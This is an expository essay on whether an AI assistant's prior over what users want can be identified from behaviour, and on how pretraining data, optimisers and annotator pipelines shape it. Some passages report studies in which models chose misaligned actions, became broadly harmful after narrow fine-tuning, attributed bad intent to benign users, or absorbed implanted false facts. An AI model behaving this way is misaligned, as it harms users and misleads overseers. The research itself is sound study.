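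Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much ambiguity remains after assuming a model of how a person's behaviour depends on her reward function. They consider three standard models: a person who always acts optimally, one who makes noisy choices that favour better actions, and a noisy chooser who also values randomness in her future choices. Under either noisy model, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible plan in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. The behaviour of a perfectly optimal person reveals less, because it shows which actions are best but usually not how she ranks the rest.

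They also show that if the observer gets the amount of noise wrong, the inferred reward still ranks plans correctly, even when the true noise level depends on the reward in an arbitrary way, but its scale may be wrong. This is harmless for a single known objective, because tripling every reward changes no decision, but it matters for an assistant that averages over several objectives. The weight w(θ) also multiplies all the utilities under one objective by a constant, so an error that is harmless in inverse reinforcement learning is enough to hide a prior.

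### How far the premises hold

The proof assumes that the assistant maximises expected utility. This is a weak assumption in one respect. *What is value* explains that, by the complete class theorem, every admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function, and possibly for more than one. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every objective and better under some. An observer can therefore find a prior that fits almost any sensible behaviour, so finding one is poor evidence that the network contains such a prior.

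Trained networks can also fall well short of optimal play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes finding learning algorithms that provably solve assistance games as an open problem. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study, an assistant earns +1 for each correct block it places or removes and −1 for each wrong one. Ignoring later consequences, the assistant should place a block only if it believes the block is more than 50% likely to be correct. With the same simulated human, the best assistant trained with PPO built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%. An observer who assumed optimal play would conclude that the PPO assistant had a very wide prior over houses, but the researchers attribute its poor performance to the noisy reward signal in training.

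Randomness in the assistant's own choices weakens the equivalence. Suppose both folder assistants choose randomly between deleting and asking, with probabilities that depend on the difference in value, as in the formula for the noisily rational human. With β at 0.1, the 90/10 assistant asks 81% of the time after one hint and the 50/50 assistant asks 89% of the time, because the 50/50 assistant's values are 1.48 times larger. Language models sample their answers, so repeated trials could in principle reveal something about the prior. But the observer would have to know that the amount of noise stays the same as evidence comes in, and a language model's training does not guarantee that.

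The other main premise is that the observer and the assistant share a model of the human. If the observer does not know how reliable the assistant thinks people's answers are, even more explanations fit its behaviour. After one hint, if the 90/10 assistant expects correct answers, it asks. If it expects users to answer correctly only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.63 and deleting 0.73, so it deletes. An observer could easily mistake its low trust in users' answers for confidence about what they want.

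In other cases the human model reduces the ambiguity. The error rate of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' noisily rational human depends on the scale of her utility. With the noise level β at 1 and the original payoffs, 27% of users who want deletion would wrongly stop it, and about one in 8,000 of the others would wrongly allow it. With the payoffs of the 50/50 assistant, both rates would be 14%. The two assistants would then learn different things from the same answer and could come to act differently. To make them equivalent again, the 50/50 assistant's human model would need a noise level of 1.8 for users who want deletion and 0.2 for the others. Skalse and Abate allow for noise that varies with the reward in this way.

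The proof also assumes that the assistant cannot influence the objective. When people can affect which state occurs, some economists use their actions to identify their beliefs, because their efforts show which states they prefer. An assistant that could change what a user wants would similarly reveal more about its payoffs, but few people would want an assistant to have that ability.

### What identifies the prior

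If the payoffs are known, the prior can be inferred from behaviour. In the Minecraft game, the designers wrote the reward, so each block that an optimal assistant places limits what its beliefs could be. Knowing one payoff that is the same for every user can be enough. Suppose the observer knows that asking a question lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.1, whatever the user wants. The 50/50 assistant then no longer behaves exactly like the 90/10 assistant. After two hints, the 50/50 assistant still asks, by a margin of 0.006, while the 90/10 assistant deletes.

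To infer a network's prior from its choices, an observer must already know its payoffs from some other source. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes a similar point about people: ordinary choices cannot test the assumption that someone has no stake in which state comes about. The reward that designers wrote may not settle the question either, because an imperfectly trained network can act on different payoffs, as the PPO assistants show.

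Another way to estimate the prior is to collect predictions that carry no stakes. A network trained with log loss to predict what users want does best by outputting accurate probabilities, as long as errors count equally for every kind of user. Suppose 90% of users want deletion and 10% do not. If training counts errors on the 10% nine times as heavily, the ideal output is proportional to the probability times the weight. The products are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9, so the network outputs 50% for deletion. Oversampling rare requests has the same effect. In both cases, the output mixes how common an objective is with how much it counts in training.

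Tsakas proposes a method for cases where the stakes cannot be removed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the husband gets an experimental drug or a placebo. Once it is clear whether he has recovered or stayed paralysed, his wife has no reason to care which he got, so her bets on that question reveal her real beliefs. Say she thinks there is a 25% chance he got the placebo if he recovers and a 56.25% chance if he does not. These can average to the 50% set by the coin toss only if she gives recovery a 20% chance overall. Her probability of recovery on the placebo, which is her original belief, is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 10%.

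Tsakas also describes a version that needs no drug trial. The wife hears that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are noise. A similar question would work for an assistant that receives a note about the user, if the note has a known chance of being noise. The method assumes Bayesian updating, which is a limitation here because results on whether language models update like Bayesians are mixed. Tsakas says the method can be adapted with additional data on how the person updates.

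The most direct option is to train part of the network to predict θ, as AssistanceZero does with its goal head. That prediction can be read without interpreting it through payoffs.

### Predictions and actions may not share a prior

All of these predictions are weakened by the possibility that the prior in a network's predictions may not be the one behind its actions. AssistanceZero is the most favourable case, because it plans with its own predictions. But Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with planning switched off, so that the head that proposes actions chose by itself. It built 27.3% of the house, compared with 27.0% with planning. Planning had shaped the action head during training, but the predictions had no direct part in its choices during the test. With planning off, correcting only the goal head would change the assistant's predictions about houses but not what it builds.

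A chat assistant's actions may not reflect the estimates it states. If asked how many people who request a clean folder want files deleted, it might answer "about 90%", since it learned from text about people and their computers. Whether it deletes files without asking also depends on preference fine-tuning, which may have rewarded prompt action. Its answer is good evidence about the implicit prior in its predictions, but treating that as the prior that governs deletion assumes that the network uses the same estimate for both.

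Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested a similar assumption in people. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, they switched participants between pairs of prior and cost function that call for the same optimal behaviour. Participants who track the prior and the costs separately have to relearn both after the switch, which should temporarily affect their responses, while those who have learned only which response works have nothing to relearn. The results supported separate tracking in a task about timing intervals, but not in one where participants adjusted their movements to a rotated visual display. If people track the two separately in only some tasks, it would be unwise to assume that a trained network always does. The same test could be run on networks by changing the mix of users and the rewards together so that the best policy stays the same.

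### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does not affect predictions of what an assistant will do in the situations it already faces. The two folder assistants ask and delete at the same moments, and their users fare equally well. Some decision theorists make the same argument about people, holding that if every pair of prior and utility predicts the same choices, it makes no difference which pair is real. Tsakas replies that observers often want to know the belief itself. An investor who consults a property expert wants to know what she thinks prices will do, not whether she will buy a house. Similarly, a developer designing a different product might want to learn from the assistant how many users mean deletion.

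The ambiguity also matters when later training changes the payoffs. Suppose a developer adds a way to restore deleted files, and retraining sets the payoffs to +1 for a wanted deletion, −0.5 for an unwanted one and −0.1 for a question. Under the first assistant's 90/10 prior, the expected payoff is 0.85 for deleting and 0.80 for asking, so it deletes. Under the other assistant's 50/50 prior, the expected payoff is 0.25 for deleting and 0.40 for asking, so it asks.

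If retraining had instead cut each assistant's existing penalty for unwanted deletions to one eighteenth, both would delete, because a proportional change preserves the equivalence. It's hard to say which of these changes fine-tuning resembles, particularly in a network that may not store beliefs and payoffs separately.

New information about the population also distinguishes the assistants. If a firm's instructions say that 97% of its staff want deletion and each assistant adopts this figure as its prior, the assistant with payoffs of +1 and −9 still asks, because asking has an expected payoff of 0.87, against 0.70 for deleting. The assistant with payoffs of +1.8 and −1.8, which began undecided, deletes (1.69 against 1.57 for asking), so it is the less careful of the two. Hints from an individual user would never reveal this difference, because they update each assistant's prior and do not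 replace it.

A change in the environment has a similar effect, even if beliefs and payoffs stay the same. Suppose one deletion in ten is permanent and users can undo the rest. An average loss of 9 could mean a loss of 9 in every case, or a loss of 90 when the files are gone for good and none otherwise. Both produce the same behaviour while the odds stay at one in ten. If the restore function breaks, the 90/10 assistant still deletes after two hints with the first payoffs, but asks with the second.

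Skalse and Abate prove that when an observer infers a reward function in one environment and applies it in another, the inferred reward can be as wrong as their measure allows, however slightly the environments differ. The same is true if the observed agent and the user of the reward discount the future at different rates. These are worst-case results, and they show only that behaviour in the first environment cannot rule out such errors.

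The ambiguity also affects which fix will work. An assistant may ask for clarification too often because its prior is too flat, in which case better data about users will help. But if its prior is accurate and it weighs rare losses too heavily, the same data will not change how often it asks.

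## How pretraining data, architecture and optimiser set the prior

Better data about users can correct a network's prior only if the prior comes from data. It could also come from the architecture or the optimiser. To distinguish these sources, researchers need experiments that change one of the three and hold the others fixed.

The log-loss argument suggests that the prior depends on the pretraining data. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies this argument to conversations. A corpus contains text by many speakers with different beliefs, emotions and goals, and a trained model's next line resembles one written by a speaker sampled from those who might have written it. Models trained on different corpora should therefore start from different assumptions about what people want.

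### What reward models inherit

Reward models start as language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they retain from them. The study tested ten leading open-weight reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every candidate word as an answer to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

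To turn the scores into a measure of values, they used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The "Big Two" list divides words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other list covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

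Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower, with a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which would not happen if a model scored a word like "success" highly in any context. On the moral list, only care showed this reversal. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction for the best and the worst thing, so they may have little to do with values.

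The same split appeared in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also compared the models through a formula for the ideal result of preference fine-tuning:

π_tuned(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

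Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward and β the strength of the tuning. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. If the starting model is 9 times as likely to delete the folder as to sort it and β is 1, sorting needs a reward 2.2 points higher to become equally likely. The formula can also be solved for the reward that would turn one model into another. For turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of 85,517 tokens and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. An inherited bias can thus enter fine-tuning twice, through the starting model and through the reward model used to tune it.

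The public reward models differ in their training recipes, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used about 77,000 comparisons from one collection, or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the 77,000-comparison run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 training steps and then stayed about the same. The choice of collection had little effect, but the amount of data mattered, and it took around 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between the Llama and Gemma models.

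That figure does not hold generally. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and their gap to the others did not close after 100,000 pairs. Another team had trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained, possibly because their method preserves the starting model's ability to generate text. The training runs also tracked only two values, and others might need more data to shift.

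The word scores show how highly a reward model rates answers to a question about values, which differs from the probability that a particular user wants a particular thing. The experiments also vary the starting model as a whole, and Llama and Gemma differ in corpus, architecture and training procedure. Christian and colleagues attribute the results to the volume of pretraining data, which is plausible, but their runs cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

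### Changing only the corpus

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies the political leaning of training documents for three model families with non-overlapping corpora. It finds that the skew of the documents correlates strongly with the stance of most base models on eight policy issues. The models also differ in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole correlation.

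Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more also read synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The researchers had based synthetic documents on some of these scenarios and kept the rest out of the training data.

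| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The effect outlasted later training. All the models then had identical instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on 270,000 pairs. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI did slightly better than the ordinary one, which Tice and colleagues cannot fully explain. They had the resources for only one training run per condition. Their scenarios measure a model's expectations of AI systems, so they show that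 a corpus can set a prior over AI behaviour, but not that it can set one over what people want.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) directly tested expectations about users. They took 1,625 scenarios from public reports on how people use chatbots and generated four matched sets of documents from them. People bring the same tasks to an assistant in every set, but their main reason differs: to help others, to exploit others, to advance themselves legitimately or simply to finish the task. In one example, a researcher asks for a literature review, either to make the findings accessible to the public (the prosocial version) or to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders (the antisocial version). They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, with three runs per set, and repeated the experiments on OLMo.

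After fine-tuning, the models described users as their training documents had. Those trained on antisocial documents attributed bad intent to 78% of benign requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. They also revised this judgement less than the other models did when shown a user's earlier requests. Either a prior heavily weighted towards bad intent or a model of humans in which a clean record is weak evidence of good intent could explain this. The shift in beliefs appeared even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the fine-tuning text. Training on discussions of misaligned AI did not reproduce the overall pattern.

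It is harder to tell whether the models' behaviour changed for the same reason. The ambiguity between beliefs and payoffs arises here too, even though the experimenters wrote the training data. In a trust game, a model receives $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. When the other player was an AI-assistant user who had dealt fairly in ten past exchanges, the prosocial and antisocial models both expected about $15 back if they sent everything, but the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones $3.70. Since their forecasts were about the same, this suggests that the documents changed what the model's choices favour as well as what it predicts about people. Antisocial training also raised scores on a questionnaire for manipulative and callous traits.

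The documents in Kumar and colleagues' experiment state their message far more uniformly than the web does. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how synthetic documents implant false facts, found that consistency between documents and direct statement of the claim matter much more than realism, and that the source's apparent credibility matters little. Ordinary web text therefore probably affects assumptions about users less than these documents did, and the claims it repeats may have more influence than the claims it documents well.

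The timing of the added text also matters. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares adding documents about compassion for animals at a similar stage with instruction tuning on the same theme. But the document-trained model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the instruction-tuned one on 0.19 million, so any difference between them could come from the amount of relevant data.

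### The prior over functions

When the training data leave a question open, a network's answer depends on its inductive bias. One way to make this precise is to put probabilities on functions, where a function is a complete rule from inputs to outputs, such as from requests to predictions about what the user wants. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define P(f) as the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f before any training. Given a training set S, Bayes' rule discards every function that makes a mistake on S and rescales the others:

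P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Suppose every training example of a folder request involves downloads, and the user always wants deletion. The rule "always delete" fits, and so does "delete unless the folder holds invoices". If random weights produce the first rule a hundred times as often as the second, it is still a hundred times as probable after training, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

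Engineers train networks with an optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than drawing weights at random until a good set turns up. Training from a random initialisation has its own probability of ending at each function. If that probability matched P(f | S), the architecture would explain which functions networks prefer, and the optimiser would only be a faster way to reach them.

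For each setting, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million small networks on binary classification tasks, with data such as handwritten digits and film reviews. They identified each function by the labels it gave to a test set, then compared how often training reached it with an estimate of P(f | S). The two correlated strongly for several architectures and variants of SGD. P(f | S) varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the tiny group of functions with high probability, which were simple and made few errors. Changing the optimiser had only small effects.

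Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the estimate assumes infinitely wide networks. They sampled finite networks by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that classified all the training images correctly. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, these networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, while SGD reached 96.3% from a standard initialisation. An earlier study reported that the two methods performed alike, but it started SGD from large weights, which effectively stopped training early. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with random sampling, so Peleg and Hein attribute that gain to the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with both, which they attribute to the architecture.

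Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the disagreement is partly due to the amount of data. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 training digits, the typical network that fitted them all scored 28.5% on new digits, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent's lead shrank with more data in most of the setups they tested, but it never disappeared.

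If the trend continued, architecture would matter more and the optimiser less for a network trained on a large corpus, but that is a long extrapolation from 600 images and about 76,000 weights. The experiments also used networks that fit every training example, which a language model cannot do because text is never fully predictable.

### Optimisers and rare users

Different optimisers find different solutions on some tasks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained small networks on synthetic clusters of points. Gradient descent found a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, found a curved one closer to the best possible. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studied Muon, a newer optimiser that has spread because it is fast. Gradient descent learns simple functions before more complex ones. Muon does not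 keep this order, and in the paper's experiments it struggled to find structure that several tasks share.

*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026), the study most relevant to users, compares optimisers on data with a hidden minority group. On a forest-cover data set, average accuracy on the majority during training was 91% with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and 88% with SGD. On the minority, it was 64% with AdamW and 51% with SGD. If the 10% of users who do not want their files deleted are like that minority, a network trained with SGD might take longer to learn that they exist, and until then its prior would be too confident. Log loss has the same ideal answer under every optimiser, so the choice of optimiser would affect how close a network gets to that answer and how soon. None of these studies measured a prior over people's objectives, so applying the result to users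 is a guess.

### Simple functions and simple accounts of people

A bias towards simple functions might also favour simple accounts of what people want. For example, "people who say 'clean up' want deletion" is a shorter rule than "people want deletion unless they share the folder, and then it depends on who else uses it". If both rules fit the comparisons in the training data, the prior over functions would favour the shorter one. The network would then give too little probability to users whom only the longer rule describes. This is a conjecture. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the simplicity of random networks explains the simplicity of trained ones only if training behaves like random sampling, which is disputed.

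Some findings on reward models fit the conjecture but don't test it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built pairs of answers that differ in one surface feature, such as length, and found that the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons. A simplicity bias could cause this, but so could training data in which the preferred answers happened to have those features more often. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds both simple biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and tangled, context-dependent ones, such as sycophancy, so reward models are not limited to simple rules.

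*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* comes closest to testing whether networks prefer broad rules. It fine-tuned language models on narrowly harmful examples. The models could learn the narrow behaviour, but they tended to become harmful in general, and the general solution was measurably more stable and efficient. This supports a preference for broad rules in large language models, although the rule concerned the model's own conduct, not its users' wishes. Even if the preference extends to users' wishes, the simplest account of them may be wrong, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that absurd explanations can also be short.

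### Where the evidence is strongest

The evidence is strongest for data. Kumar and colleagues kept the model and training procedure fixed, changed only the motives in the documents, and measured what the model then assumed about users, with repeated runs and a second model. Their documents are synthetic, and no comparable experiment has varied the mix of users in ordinary web text. No one has yet run the corresponding experiment for architecture or optimiser, which would train two designs, or one design with two optimisers, on the same corpus and compare how much bad intent each resulting model attributes to the same benign requests. For now, we can only infer the effect of either on a prior over human objectives from small classifiers.

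## Whose preferences the training data carry

Millions of people wrote the text in a pretraining corpus, but a few dozen may supply the comparisons for preference fine-tuning. The developer recruits and instructs these annotators, chooses the prompts, generates the answers to compare, and decides how to handle ties and disagreements. Each choice can change how common a preference appears to be, even if every annotator answers honestly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents these steps for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

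### Recruitment, instructions and prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To select them, researchers flagged sensitive texts and ranked answers themselves, then looked for candidates who agreed with them at least roughly 75% of the time. They also graded the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts. This method relies on the assumption that users want what the researchers want. A candidate who honestly disagreed on three comparisons in ten would usually fall below the cutoff.

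Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, and Americans, at 17%.

The contractors had to infer what the user who wrote each prompt wanted, and skip prompts where this was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's reading may differ from what the user meant. Even if annotators understand users perfectly, their labels can hide differences in what users want. An annotator who knows that 90% of people asking for a clean folder want deletion, and who gives her best guess, will choose deletion every time. If all annotators do this, the labels will be unanimous even though users are split nine to one. If annotators instead chose what they would want for their own folders, their labels would reproduce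 that split, provided they resembled the users. Skipping unclear prompts also removes the requests for which an assistant most needs a wide prior.

The order of priorities also mattered. During training, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions listed asking for clarification as helpful only when a request was "too confusing". A request to clean up a folder is not confusing, so an annotator could easily mark a question about it as unnecessary.

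Customers wrote about 26,600 of the 33,200 prompts used to train the reward model, typing them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Contractors wrote the rest. For most of the project, the customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees and was therefore skewed towards the company's own networks. About 96% of the data was in English. The researchers limited each customer to 200 prompts and removed prompts with the same long opening, so heavy users' requests appear less often in the data than in actual use. Customers may also want different things from their own users, as in Ouyang and colleagues' example of a business that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

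### Ties, votes and discarded labels

Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the developers turned the ranking into pairs. The labelling page encouraged ties, but the developers dropped them for training. Suppose 80% of annotators consider deleting a folder and asking before deleting it equally good, 15% prefer deleting it, and 5% prefer asking. Without the ties, the data show a three-to-one preference for deletion and don't record that most annotators had no preference.

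To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Where contractors overlapped, they agreed 73% of the time. That figure would result if every comparison divided people 84 to 16, but also if people were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%. A developer can't learn from a single label how divided people are over the folder request.

The small pool of contractors did not seem to have unusual preferences. A second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, about as often as the first group did. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. But all these contractors were recruited through the same two companies, so the results provide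 little evidence about the preferences of users elsewhere.

Collecting several labels per prompt does not preserve minority preferences if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) describes how majority voting hides minority values, and how a skewed annotator pool does the same without any vote. If 90% of annotators prefer deletion, a majority of three picks it 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. If the developer keeps only the prompts on which three annotators agree, the annotators prefer deletion in 99.9% of those that remain. All three methods look like quality control but produce a narrower prior than the one in the annotators' answers.

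Parappan and Henao propose keeping the individual labels, grouping them by the values behind them and requiring calibration within each group. In the earlier example, where 90% of staff in one kind of office and 60% in the other want deletion, a model that always predicts 75% is calibrated across all staff but off by 15 points in each office. One version of their method clusters annotators' written reasons to find the groups, then uses the rater's reason to choose a group at test time. That version has no written reason to work from when a user types only "clean up this folder".

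### What developers disclose

The InstructGPT account does not describe how OpenAI or anyone else collects labels today. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues noted in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that the data and annotators behind OpenAI's production systems were not public. No developer of a leading commercial assistant appears to have published a comparable survey of its annotators since, or the proportions of its labels that come from annotators, users and AI systems, so it is not publicly known whose preferences those labels carry.

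Researchers rely on open data sets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), compares three of them. HH, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM, from 2024, records the backgrounds of the people who gave each judgement. The paper introduces the third, Community Alignment, which was built at Meta with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

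| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US and UK, 473 people | All five countries, 2,215 people |

HH does not record which annotator made which comparison, so nobody can recover the minority's answers from it. Researchers can recover them from Community Alignment, at least for the prompts with ten or more annotators. Meta's release of that dataset shows what a developer can disclose, but not which data Meta uses for its own products.

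### Comparing models with populations

Without information about annotators, researchers can compare the finished models with surveys of the public. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States and computed the probability that nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each answer. They scored the match with the population, or with one of 60 demographic groups, as

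alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

averaged over questions. N is the number of answers and W the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it moves. With two answers, the score is one minus the difference between the probabilities. If 90% of people choose the first answer, a model that gives it 99% scores 0.91, and so does one that gives it 81%. The score therefore does not distinguish a prior that is too confident from one that is too wide.

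Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 demographic groups matched the overall population's opinions better than any of the models did. For most models, the gap was about as large as that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained only on web text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback shifted towards liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. All the models matched people aged 65 and over poorly, an age group missing from the InstructGPT survey. They caution that these results do not identify the annotators of the production models.

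The loss of variety in the model's answers was a larger change than the shift in politics. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 for how closely its answers matched those of liberals and 0.772 for very conservative people. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661, so it matched even liberals less well. It had come to resemble the most common liberal opinion, but it often gave one answer more than 99% probability, including approval of President Biden, while real liberals disagree with one another.

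Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same approach to seven open reward models. She converted each model's answer scores into probabilities, using the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, and compared them with responses to 493 of the Pew questions and with PRISM's participants. On PRISM, where she used a different distance measure, the best model scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. Doubling all of a model's scores leaves its ranking of answers unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme, which changes the alignment, so these figures should be interpreted with care.

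The ordering of the groups was more consistent across models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, reaching 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for US citizenship. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. In this they resemble the base models in the 2023 study more than the feedback-tuned ones, which fits Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from pretraining. Elle collected most of her data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

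She also tested whether a prompt naming a group, such as "female", brought a reward model closer to that group's opinions. Across 180 groups it made little difference, and most models did better without the prompt. In the 2023 study, similar prompts modestly improved most language models but did not remove the gaps between groups. So the models responded weakly even to a direct statement about the user, although a person's sex or income is often poor evidence of their opinions.

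Opinions about gun laws are also only an indirect measure of what people want from an assistant. Zhang and colleagues measured this more directly in a survey of 15,000 people by the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. One was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the others by hand, in most cases to represent the two ends and the middle of one of two scales from the World Values Survey. The first scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, the second from economic and physical security to self-expression.

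In every country, people's choices varied widely, centred on the balanced answers. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers fell at the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest score on both scales. The main analysis excludes choices of the default Llama answer, so it may understate how many people are content with what models usually write. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

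### What annotators can choose from

The narrow range of the models' answers also limits the labels. Annotators usually choose among two to four answers written by a language model, so they cannot pick an answer they are not shown. Suppose a model would delete the folder in 90% of its answers and sort it in 10%. Four independent answers would then include both options only 34% of the time. If earlier training has raised deletion to 99%, this falls to 4%, so a stronger prior in the starting model gives annotators fewer chances to correct it.

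Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four answers to the 60 survey prompts contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one security-minded answer 30% of the time, averaged over the models. When they instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether the difference affects training. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers: several drawn independently from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and several written together by the same Llama model. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked whichever answer better expressed a given value. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the original model on that value in only about half of comparisons. Models fine-tuned on the answers written together won roughly 70–90%. Asking one model for variety worked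 better than collecting answers from 21 models, presumably because those models already resembled one another. GPT-4o both chose the labels and scored the results, so its mistakes could affect both, but this was equally true for all three sets.

### Users and AI raters

Users of a deployed assistant don't have to guess the intent behind a request when they rate the answer, because they made the request themselves. PRISM's participants likewise rated answers in their own conversations, and Community Alignment's annotators wrote every prompt after the first. But deployment feedback counts only the users who choose to leave a rating. Suppose the assistant deletes every folder, which satisfies 90% of users and loses files for the other 10%. If 2% of the satisfied users leave a positive rating and 20% of those who lost files complain, complaints make up 53% of the ratings.

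A reward model trained on those ratings would overestimate how many people want their files kept. It might still serve users better, because people who lose more may complain more, so the rate of complaint gives some information about the stakes, which comparisons leave out. But the ratings mix how common a wish is with how strongly people feel about it, and they also depend on unrelated things, such as how easy the button is to find. People who stopped using the product leave no ratings.

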